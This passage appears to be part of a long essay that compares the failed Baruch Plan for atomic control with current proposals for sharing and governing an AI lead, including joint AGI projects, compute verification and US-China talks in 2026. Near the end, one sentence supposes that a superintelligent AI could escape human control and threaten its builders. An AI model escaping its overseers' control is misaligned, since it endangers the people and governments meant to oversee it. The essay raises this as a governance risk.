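The cables show that Stalin read drafts closely and approved changes to the Soviet position on control. They cannot show what he would have accepted, because he would have needed to choose his words carefully whether he wanted an agreement or only wanted to avoid blame for refusing one. The cables also date from the last months of 1946, after Gromyko had rejected the American plan, so they do not record the original decision.

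Soviet officials also had reasons to leave things out of their reports. At the London conference, Byrnes joked to Molotov that if the Soviets did not stop stalling, he would pull an atomic bomb out of his hip pocket. Molotov did not report this to Stalin, and Radchenko suggests he feared seeming too soft. Historians who had only Molotov's cables would not know about the exchange.

Stalin's orders to the bomb programme are better evidence of what he wanted, because they committed money, materials and hundreds of thousands of people, and he never expected foreigners to read them. Historians have found no order in which he told officials to work out what inspection the Soviet Union could safely accept. One may still turn up, since Russia continues to declassify papers from the programme, but every release so far has fitted Holloway's account.

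### Other offers the United States could have made

Bohr had wanted to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before anyone used it. Holloway agreed with him when he began his book, but had changed his mind by the time he finished it. He thinks Stalin would have wanted his own bomb anyway and might have taken the news as a threat. But he still believes Truman should have told Stalin at Potsdam about the weapon and the plan to use it on Japan, and proposed talks about what to do with it after the war, as an official committee on the bomb had advised. Holloway thinks this might have reduced the distrust that followed.

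An early approach would have come while the Soviet programme was still small, so Stalin would have given up little by stopping it. But the United States had not yet shown that the bomb worked, and Stalin had a war to finish. He would probably have listened, promised to discuss the matter and kept his scientists at work.

Chace (1996), in *Sharing the Atom Bomb*, suggests that the Cold War might never have happened if Acheson's plan had succeeded. Presenting the Acheson-Lilienthal Report without Baruch's changes would have avoided six months of argument over punishment, and Acheson might have been a more flexible negotiator. But like Baruch's plan, the Report called for an early uranium survey and set no date for the United States to give up its bombs, and its terms on mine ownership were more demanding for Moscow than Baruch's. Gromyko also told the Commission that the Soviet Union could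 not accept the American proposals "either as a whole or in their separate parts", according to OSTI's *International Control*. The unamended Report might have exposed the disagreement over ownership sooner, but it offered no way to settle it.

Dropping only the veto clause would have been easier. If Acheson and Lippmann were right that punishing a great power meant war under any voting rule, the United States would have lost almost nothing by dropping it. But Zaidi and Dafoe point out that Baruch had left himself little room to give up the clause, because he had so often told the American public it was essential. Since Moscow had already given way on the Authority's routine votes, a concession on punishment might have ended the dispute over voting, but the disputes over ownership, access and the American bombs would have remained.

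Simultaneous steps came closer to what Moscow was asking for by 1948. But the United States could have destroyed its bombs in a few months, while inspectors would have needed years to search the Soviet Union. For the exchange to be fair, each American step would have had to wait for a Soviet step of similar value, and the two governments did not agree on what the steps were worth.

A more limited exchange might have been possible in 1946. The United States could have offered to stop making bombs, a step Baruch's aide Lindsay had considered, if the Soviet Union let inspectors visit a few declared laboratories and mines. The American stock grew by only a few bombs in the next year and a half, so the United States would have given up very little by stopping. Stalin would probably have refused, since the visits might have exposed his programme. But Washington would have learned more from that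 refusal than from his rejection of the whole Baruch Plan, because he could not have given the veto or majority rule as his reason.

Zubok has speculated that if Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945, his successors "might have chosen a more accommodating course toward the United States". Molotov and Beria, two of the likely successors, had each run the atomic project, so they knew what they would be giving up. Stalin's death in March 1953 is a partial test of this idea. The new leaders helped end the Korean War within months, but they tested a thermonuclear weapon that August and went on to build larger ones. By then they already had the bomb and the United States had about a thousand, so they were in a harder position than successors in 1945 would have been. Their conduct suggests that a different leader might have improved relations without giving up the weapon.

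Some Americans wanted a threat instead of a better offer. In *If Russia Strikes* (1949), the military analyst George Eliot called for an ultimatum that the United States would bomb Soviet atomic plants unless Moscow accepted the Baruch Plan. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that this was practical. American planners did not know where many of the plants were, the United States had demobilized most of its army, and the American public did not want another war. The Soviet Union could also have occupied western Europe in response.

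### Was failure overdetermined?

Zaidi and Dafoe judge that there were more than enough causes for the plan to fail. Any plan would have had to overcome the problem of the order of steps and the conflict between inspection and secrecy. Support was also weak in both governments, and American policy was confused. They think better policymaking alone would not have changed the result. Success would have required a much larger change, such as a Soviet Union content to be the junior power, fewer conflicts in Europe and Asia, equal military strength, or leaders who worried far more about an arms race.

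One reply is that these obstacles were not independent. Suppose there were four, each with an even chance of disappearing. If they were independent, all four would disappear about 6 per cent of the time (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5). If they all depended on the same thing, such as how much the leaders feared an atomic war, they would disappear together half the time. Zaidi and Dafoe acknowledge that the obstacles affected one another. They also warn that this is a single case, in which one large shock could have changed the outcome, and that they had much less historical work to draw on for the Soviet side.

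The judgement that no offer could have succeeded is convincing for the full Baruch Plan, offered to Stalin after August 1945. He had made the bomb his first priority and expected it soon, and he would not open the country to the searches the plan needed. Dropping any one of the American terms would not have changed this. The judgement is less convincing if success means something smaller, like a pause in production or a limit on the two arsenals. Neither government proposed anything of that kind, so nobody knows how the other would have responded.

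### The arms race

The Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. Its designers had largely copied the American plutonium bomb because they were under pressure to finish quickly and knew that the design worked. The speed shocked Americans, but Kurchatov had originally promised a bomb in 1947. Beria did not fully trust his own scientists, and soon after the explosion he asked Mikhail Meshcheryakov, a physicist who had been one of the Soviet observers at Bikini, whether it had looked like the American tests there.

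The next round of the arms race began within months. At the end of January 1950, Truman announced that the United States would develop a hydrogen bomb. Soviet physicists had recommended developing one the previous summer, but Beria had not acted. After Truman's announcement he called for draft decrees, and Stalin signed them before the end of February. In November 1952 the United States tested a device with the force of about ten million tons of high explosive, several hundred times that of the Nagasaki bomb. The Soviet Union tested a comparable design, with a force of 1.6 million tons, in November 1955.

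The American stockpile grew even faster than the power of each bomb, according to figures that the US government later declassified.

| Year | 1946 | 1947 | 1948 | 1949 | 1950 | 1953 | 1957 | 1959 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American nuclear weapons | 9 | 13 | 50 | 170 | 299 | 1,169 | 5,543 | 12,298 |

Holloway thinks the Soviet Union had about a tenth as many nuclear weapons as the United States for most of this period. He also describes a Russian study which concluded that the United States could not have won a war against the Soviet Union with its 1953 arsenal, but could have turned the country into a radioactive desert with its 1957 arsenal. Few people in 1946 had imagined arsenals this large, which may be why so many officials thought they could safely let the talks fail.

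### The narrower bargains

The six governments' consultations on atomic control stopped in January 1950, when the Soviet Union walked out over who should hold China's seat. On 11 January 1952 the General Assembly dissolved the Commission and gave its work to a new Disarmament Commission, which also dealt with conventional weapons.

The next serious proposal was much smaller. President Eisenhower told the General Assembly on 8 December 1953 that governments should contribute fissile material to an international agency for peaceful uses. The U.S. State Department's *History of IAEA Negotiations* traces the International Atomic Energy Agency to this speech. Moscow was sceptical at first but, according to Holloway's *The Soviet Union and the Creation of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2016), came to see the agency as a source of influence and scientific contacts, and did not want the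 United States to dominate peaceful atomic energy.

The agency began work in 1957. It could help countries with peaceful projects and inspect those projects, but it did not own the world's reactors or control anyone's bombs. Developing countries resisted even the inspections, fearing that these would divide the world into atomic "haves" and "have-nots", as the University of Vienna's *The IAEA's Early History* puts it. The Soviet Union supported India and others in opposing the inspections.

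In the 1960s Washington and Moscow found a shared interest in stopping other countries from getting the bomb. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 allowed the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China to keep their weapons because each had tested one before 1967. The Baruch Plan, by contrast, had aimed to abolish the bomb (Carnegie Endowment, 2005).

| | Baruch Plan, 1946 | International Atomic Energy Agency, 1957 | Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 |
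|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous plants | The Authority owns or manages them | Countries keep them | Countries keep them |
| Existing bombs | The United States disposes of them once controls work | Not covered | Five countries keep them and promise to negotiate in good faith on disarmament |
| Inspection | Everywhere | Mainly projects that the agency assists or that governments submit | All peaceful nuclear material in member countries without bombs |
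| Violations | The Security Council punishes them, with no veto | The agency can end its help and report to the Security Council | The agency reports to the Security Council |
| Shared benefits | Power, fuel leases and tracers | Technical help and materials | A right to peaceful nuclear energy and a promise of cooperation |

Washington and Moscow could agree on the Non-Proliferation Treaty because neither had to give up its bombs or let foreigners search its territory. Other countries accepted the restrictions partly because their neighbours would have to accept them too, and some because they had an ally with nuclear weapons. The Security Council veto over punishments, which Baruch had tried to remove, stayed in place. Since 1971, when the People's Republic took over China's UN seat, the five countries that the treaty allows to have nuclear weapons have been the same five that hold this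 veto.

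## What the case shows about sharing a lead in AI

The United States leads in artificial intelligence, as it did in atomic energy in 1946, and researchers have studied the Baruch Plan to learn what a government can do with such a lead. Most treat the plan as a warning. Some think the American terms were at fault and a better offer could work, while others doubt that a single authority could ever control a technology that powerful states want.

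### Lessons that AI researchers have drawn

In 2021, Zaidi and Dafoe drew nine lessons from the Baruch Plan, most of them about how governments make policy. They found that officials may take up proposals that would normally look naive, but these may need support from people who care mainly about national power. They also warned that a government that attempts cooperation may lose strategic, diplomatic or technological ground. Because this is a single case, they advised readers to study how people reasoned at each point instead of relying on the outcome.

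*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that apply nuclear history to AI. One of them, a RAND report by Boudreaux and colleagues, deals directly with the problem of an offer made by the country in the lead. In Hatz's summary, Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that Moscow rejected the Baruch Plan as an attempt to secure American dominance, and that a rival will not think an offer fair if it locks in one country's lead. They think the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop the bomb from spreading. They doubt that the major powers will agree on AI until they share some idea of what a stable balance would look like.

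The plan's unfair terms only partly explain the Soviet refusal. Stalin was already building his own bomb and would probably have refused fairer terms too. A country that leads in AI could likewise make a generous offer and be refused, if the country behind it was determined to have the strongest systems itself.

Hatz also describes how Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager took encouragement from 1946 and revived the Acheson-Lilienthal Report's idea of international control. They admit that it would require countries to give up a good deal of sovereignty and has no modern precedent. Hatz defends such comparisons, arguing that a failed policy can be instructive even if atomic energy and AI are not alike.

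Campaigners and bloggers also cite the plan. *Cold War to Code War*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, blames the failed talks for the nuclear stand-off that followed, which overstates their importance. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) suggests that an agency with narrow enforcement powers may be far more feasible than a monopoly over the technology. The history of the International Atomic Energy Agency partly supports this, but that agency never limited the American or Soviet arsenals. An AI agency that left the two leading countries alone would do nothing about the race between them.

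### What a leader could hand over

Current proposals differ in what the leading country would hand over and in how easily it could take it back.

| What the leader hands over | Example | What the leader could do in a quarrel |
|---|---|---|
| Income | Cash transfers, shares in AI companies, a global fund | Stop or freeze the payments |
| Access to models | Use of a model over the internet | Cut off access at once |
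| Computing power | Rented data centres or exported chips | Cut off rented chips, or refuse to replace exported ones |
| A vote | A seat in a joint project | Outvote the others or leave, depending on the rules |
| The ability to build | Published research | Stop publishing, but not recall what is already out |

Dennis, Manning and colleagues study several of these options in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (2025). They classify sharing computing power, data and training methods as benefit sharing. But in the terms used for the Baruch Plan, it would be power sharing if a country received enough of these to build its own models.

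Income is the safest thing to share because it spreads no dangerous technology. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) mentions royalties, taxes withheld at the source of the income, treaties and international funds as ways to share it. It also argues that an AI company's home country is not the only one with a claim on the profits, since workers, data and energy in many other countries may have contributed to them. But a country that received a share would have no say over what the company built.

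A government can share a model through an API, a connection that lets outside software use the model without holding a copy, or by handing over the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a project led by the United States with its allies, in which users in every member country could reach the finished model through an API. But the allies might want the weights. The United States could cut off an API overnight, whereas an ally with the weights and enough chips could keep running the model. Lilienthal's consultants made a similar distinction when they proposed letting countries own power reactors but only lease the fuel.

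According to Dennis and colleagues, a leading country may have selfish reasons to share, such as winning partners, enforcing its export controls or rewarding countries that follow safety rules. *Sharing the AI Windfall* examines how the US government could use money or monitored access to its best models to bring other states into agreements. Dennis and colleagues warn that a powerful country could also use these benefits to coerce a weaker one. Gromyko feared that a hostile majority would use its control of atomic plants in a similar way.

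They also note that the benefits of AI may spread without any agreement. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are already available in most countries, so ordinary access may be worth little in a negotiation. Radioactive tracers also became a weak inducement once the United States began exporting them without a treaty.

### A joint project with an American majority

Some proposals would also give other countries a vote. The closest to Baruch's Authority is the Multinational AGI Consortium, which Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed in 2023. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly a system that can do nearly all the work people do. The consortium would be the only body in the world allowed to develop the most advanced AI. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) lists it among earlier ideas for treaties.

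*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, sets out a more detailed design, including a draft treaty. Forethought presents the design as work in progress and expects many of the specifics to be wrong. The design is modelled on Intelsat, which built the first global system of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) argues that Intelsat is a better precedent than the Manhattan Project because AGI will probably have mainly commercial uses.

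Intelsat began in 1964 with the United States owning about 61 per cent of it, and it worked well. But the Soviet Union stayed out and in 1971 founded a rival organisation, Intersputnik, with its allies. Intelsat is therefore good evidence that a leader can share a valuable technology with its friends, but weak evidence that it can do so with its main rival.

Forethought proposes nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The last four matter because of their place in the supply chain for advanced chips. China could join later, but Forethought presumes that the United States would not accept it as a founder.

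Countries would have votes in proportion to their shares. The United States would hold 52 per cent and the other eight founders 15 per cent between them. Another 10 per cent would go to all countries "in good standing", meaning those that had agreed not to train very large models on their own. Other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23 per cent in stages, though companies would not get votes.

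Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or what limits to put on its goals, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The United States alone, or any four founders together, could block a major decision.

China could not block a major decision unless some American allies voted with it. Even if it joined, bought the whole 23 per cent, and won over every country that held part of the reserved 10 per cent, it would have 33 per cent of the votes, just short of the third it needed. The founders would have the other 67 per cent. The Soviet Union would have been in much the same position on the Authority's board.

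The allies' protection is also weaker in the draft treaty, which leaves out the founders' separate vote. If companies bought all of the 23 per cent and their shares were not counted in votes, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77, just over two-thirds and enough to make even the major decisions alone.

If China stayed outside the project but in good standing, it would get very little. Half of the reserved 10 per cent would be divided equally among countries and half by population. If every country qualified, China, with about 17 per cent of the world's people, would receive about 0.9 per cent of the shares. It would also get cheap but restricted access to the models, the right to trade in AI products, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty. The promise would be worth more than the shares if Beijing believed it, but the country with the most to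 gain from breaking it would control the project.

Forethought says that limiting other countries' influence makes the plan more feasible, because Washington would have more reason to accept it. Those limits would also give Beijing less reason to accept it. Baruch had a similar problem in 1946, because the terms that reassured Congress and the American public alarmed Moscow.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) considers a different order, in which countries first restrict AI development and may lift the restrictions once they set up a joint global project. If the treaty required a particular country to join the project, that country could keep the restrictions in force by staying out. This would give a follower real leverage, which Forethought's design does not, but the leader would have to accept the follower's veto over its own return to AI development.

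### Opening the research to everyone

*AI 2040*, published by the AI Futures Project in 2026, recommends nearly the opposite of sharing benefits alone. In its Plan A scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence (AI that is smarter than humans in every way), and they delay it until 2040. Companies have to make all their AI research public, and dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders.

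The agreement depends on "mutually assured compute destruction", the plan's term for its method of deterrence. Each side accepts that if it breaks the deal, the other could destroy the computing power it needs for AI. The idea is adapted from nuclear deterrence, but the targets would be data centres instead of cities.

Under this plan, the leader would deliberately give away much of its lead. The AI Futures Project expects that whoever wins a race will not be far ahead anyway, and that the winners could lose control of their systems or gain control over everyone else. Public research would let each government see what the other's companies were doing, and having several companies at the frontier would keep any one group from holding all the power.

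A historical argument from Toby Ord, summarised by Hatz, supports part of this. Ord concludes from the success of Soviet spies at Los Alamos that rival AI teams would also stay close behind a secretive leader. If so, the leader loses less by publishing than it seems. Lilienthal's consultants made the same argument for giving up an atomic monopoly that would soon end anyway.

The AI Futures Project recommends Plan A but does not expect it to happen. The plan's weak point is that published research would also reach people outside the deal. Dennis and colleagues count this as a danger of sharing in general, since more countries and groups could get systems with dangerous capabilities. Control of the chips would then have to provide most of the protection that secrecy provides now.

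### Four questions for each plan

The Baruch Plan failed over the order of steps, voting, inspection and what each side would have left if the deal collapsed. The table examines the same issues for Forethought's project, Plan A, and a simpler bargain that Dennis and colleagues discuss, in which countries get access to AI as long as they follow safety rules.

| | Baruch Plan | Access in return for following rules | Forethought's project | Plan A |
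|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who moves first? | The Soviet Union, by opening its territory | The two sides can move together | The follower, by halting its largest training runs | Both accept limits; the leader gives up more secrets |
| Who can be outvoted? | The Soviet Union | The follower has no vote | Everyone except the United States | Neither, if the threat against each side's chips is equal |
| What does inspection reveal? | Mines, plants and possible military targets | The follower's data centres and large training runs | The same, for countries outside the project | Research everywhere, and where the chips are |
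| What does the leader keep if the deal fails? | Its bombs, plants and knowledge | Everything | Half the data centres and most of the expertise | Its chips, unless somebody destroys them |

Offering access in return for following rules best handles the question of which side must act first. The leader can supply access and the follower can comply one month at a time, so neither risks much at once. The bargain gets harder when the rule is to stop building stronger models, because the follower falls further behind and cannot quickly catch up. If it is six months behind and pauses for a year while the leader continues, it will be eighteen months behind.

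This is the main difficulty with Forethought's project from a Chinese point of view. Countries would need permission to train any model with more than 10<sup>27</sup> arithmetic operations, and the project would fund training runs perhaps three or ten times as large as companies would otherwise attempt. China would give up its own programme while the American-led one sped up.

The project would protect its members against the United States better than the Baruch Plan would have protected the Soviet Union. Half of the data centres would be in other founding countries, and the leaders of every founding country would have a switch that could shut the centres down. If technically possible, the project would also encrypt and divide the weights so that nobody could use them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. The consultants of 1946 could offer only a year's warning if a government seized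 a plant. But an American government that broke the deal would still have the engineers, and it would need only one complete copy of the weights to get around the two-thirds rule. China would have no switch unless it became a founder.

Under Plan A, inspection would leave both sides open to attack, because each government would know where the other's chips were. In 1946 a survey of Soviet territory would have exposed only the Soviet Union. Hatz describes a related idea by Hendrycks and colleagues, in which the threat of sabotage deters either side from trying to dominate through AI. The threat works only if each side can find enough of the other's chips, so a hidden data centre would be as dangerous to this arrangement as a hidden plutonium plant would have been to Baruch's.

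### Differences between AI and the bomb

In 1946 the US government owned Oak Ridge, Hanford and every American bomb, so it could offer to hand them over. Private companies own today's leading AI models. The government would have to pass laws, sign contracts or buy the companies out before it could carry out a similar offer, and the companies would lobby over the terms. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) points out that AI development is spread over tens of firms and many countries, and recommends norms of behaviour instead of attempts to lock the technology down. But few firms can build the strongest models, so the objection is weaker against an agreement that covers only those models.

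The gap between the leading countries is also smaller than it was in 1946. The Soviet Union had no bomb then, but China already builds advanced AI, and its best models are only months behind the American ones. Access to American models would therefore benefit China only to the extent that they are better than its own. Groves expected the American stages to take five years or more, and a transition that long would last several times longer than a lead of months. An agreement for both countries to stop at the same level would suit the situation better than one in which the leader gradually gave up a monopoly.

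A leader can also misjudge its lead. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* recounts that an American intelligence report of 1949 gave mid-1953 as the most likely date for a Soviet bomb and 1950 as the earliest. The Soviets tested one within months. American officials who judge China by its shortage of advanced chips may be repeating Groves's mistake about Soviet uranium.

Companies already earn large revenues from AI, so a leader has more benefits to share than in 1946. Sharing also calms a rivalry more when the benefits are a larger part of what the rivals are competing for. But a country that relied on foreign AI for much of its economy would suffer more if the supplier cut it off. Limits on AI would also do more economic harm than limits on atomic energy. Zaidi and Dafoe note that governments could control the nuclear supply chain with little disruption to industry, and computer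 chips have far more uses than uranium.

Verification looks harder for AI, though how much harder is in dispute. A thief has to remove plutonium to steal it, but can copy a model's weights and leave nothing missing. Researchers have therefore concentrated on the chips. In Hatz's review, Baker argues that inspectors could reduce the problem to a level that nuclear inspectors have handled, provided that they monitor hardware and governments develop the methods early. Sastry and colleagues are more cautious, noting that chips emit no radiation and that hardware controls would not help once somebody had released a model's weights.

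Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, propose a register of chips, audits of data centres, and hardware that refuses to run very large training jobs. They say that some of the hardware is not ready, and point out that any fixed limit goes out of date because better methods need less computing power for the same result. If the amount needed halved every year, a model that takes 10<sup>27</sup> operations today would take 1.25 × 10<sup>26</sup> in three years, and a country could train it well below the old limit. Plan A would probably make this worse, since open research would spread better methods faster.

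The Soviet Union could be safe from the United States with fewer bombs. Once a country can survive an attack and strike back, more weapons add little, which Zaidi and Dafoe call a plateau in strategic value. They see no obvious plateau for AI. If there is none, a follower cannot be content with second place, and a leader has more to fear from giving up its position. Promises would also be harder to trust, because the winner might become strong enough to break them. If there is a plateau and China reaches it soon, the two countries could be in roughly the same position as the superpowers before the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

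Finally, unlike a bomb, a superintelligent AI system could escape human control, and it would then threaten the country that built it as well as that country's rivals. This gives the leading country and its rivals a common interest that was much weaker in 1946. It also weakens the case for spreading the ability to build such systems, because any of the builders could cause an accident. But the common interest will lead to an agreement only if both governments believe the danger is real. Hiroshima showed everyone what an atomic bomb could do, while Zaidi and Dafoe observe that AI accidents are harder to picture and more theoretical.

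Horowitz and Kahn (2025) reject the nuclear comparison as a guide because of these differences in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*. They think it raises expectations too high and distracts from practical rules for particular uses of AI. They are right that nobody should copy the Authority or the International Atomic Energy Agency directly. But the Baruch Plan's problems with voting and the order of steps came from distrust between two governments, and would arise over any technology that both thought decisive.

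### When a follower might settle for benefits

Most countries have accepted the benefits of nuclear technology without acquiring nuclear weapons, which Asterisk's essay presents as a counterexample to the belief that powerful technologies always spread widely. Many countries that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty could not have built a bomb soon anyway. A follower in AI might make the same choice if it was far behind or feared the race more than it feared dependence.

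An example with invented values shows how much each of these matters. Suppose that catching up is worth 100 to the follower, failing to catch up is worth 10, and a disaster caused by the race costs it 100. The leader offers benefits worth 40, with no share in control. If the follower has a chance *c* of catching up and puts the chance of a disaster at *d*, then racing is worth

(1 − *d*)(100*c* + 10(1 − *c*)) − 100*d*

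| Follower's position | Chance of catching up | Chance of disaster | Value of racing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close behind, with little fear of the race | 50% | 5% | 47 | Race |
| Far behind | 10% | 5% | 13 | Accept the benefits |
| Close behind, with more fear of the race | 50% | 20% | 24 | Accept the benefits |

A close follower in this example should accept if it thinks the chance of disaster is above about 10 per cent. But it also has to believe that the benefits will keep coming. If it thinks the chance of that is only 60 per cent, the offer is worth 24, and the chance of disaster has to exceed 20 per cent before it should accept. The example also assumes that accepting removes the danger. If the leader carried on alone towards a system it might not control, the follower would still face much of the risk after giving up the race.

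Countries such as Brazil or Kenya may be in the second row of the table. China is closer to the first or third, depending on how much its leaders fear the race, so the willingness of other countries to accept benefits without power is weak evidence about China. Its choices about chips suggest it wants its own supply. In November 2026 Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said that China could still buy one advanced Nvidia chip, the H200, under licence but was placing few orders while it built up its own chip industry, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent had reason to stress how little the United States was selling, but a country that feared being cut off would act as he described.

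### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Neither the American nor the Chinese government has made an offer like Baruch's for AI. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical statements from both governments, except that the American one uses the term "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI.

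Trump and Xi differed in public from the leaders of 1946, when American officials spoke of the danger of atomic weapons and Stalin played it down. *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) reports that Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi said that it must develop under human control. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump was also reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. Public remarks are weak evidence of what either leader would sign, but a leader who does not fear the race has little reason to make concessions to end it.

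In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the United States and China expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange would be a small step suited to governments that have little trust in each other, but *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) warns that joint work on safety can speed up a rival's progress, expose sensitive information or create openings for harm.

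On 16 November the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips Chinese users could rent in other countries' data centres. Three days later Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without a human involved. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026) reported a broader agreement on AI safety.

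Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the rule on military operations will work. Like the Soviet draft convention of 1946, the rule is a prohibition with no stated way to check compliance. An inspector could see a missile but not whether a person or a program had decided to launch it. The rule is easier to accept than Gromyko's ban because neither country has to give up a weapon, but it also gives each side less protection.

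The two countries could work on verification before they agree on any limits. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) cites the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists jointly tested ways to measure underground nuclear explosions. These methods were meant to check a limit that the two governments had set by treaty in 1974, fourteen years earlier. A fixed limit on AI can go out of date in a few years, so the two countries would do better to develop the verification methods first.

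The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump signed with AI companies on 29 September 2026, consists of voluntary commitments by the companies and offers nothing to China. Dennis and colleagues suggested the United Nations' Global Dialogue on AI Governance as a possible place to discuss benefit sharing, but the UN has no leading models or chips of its own to share.

In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation, possibly based in Shanghai, and said that China would share its experience and products with developing countries. Only the United States had atomic technology to offer in 1946, but a developing country today can bargain with two suppliers of AI, so it has less to fear from depending on either.
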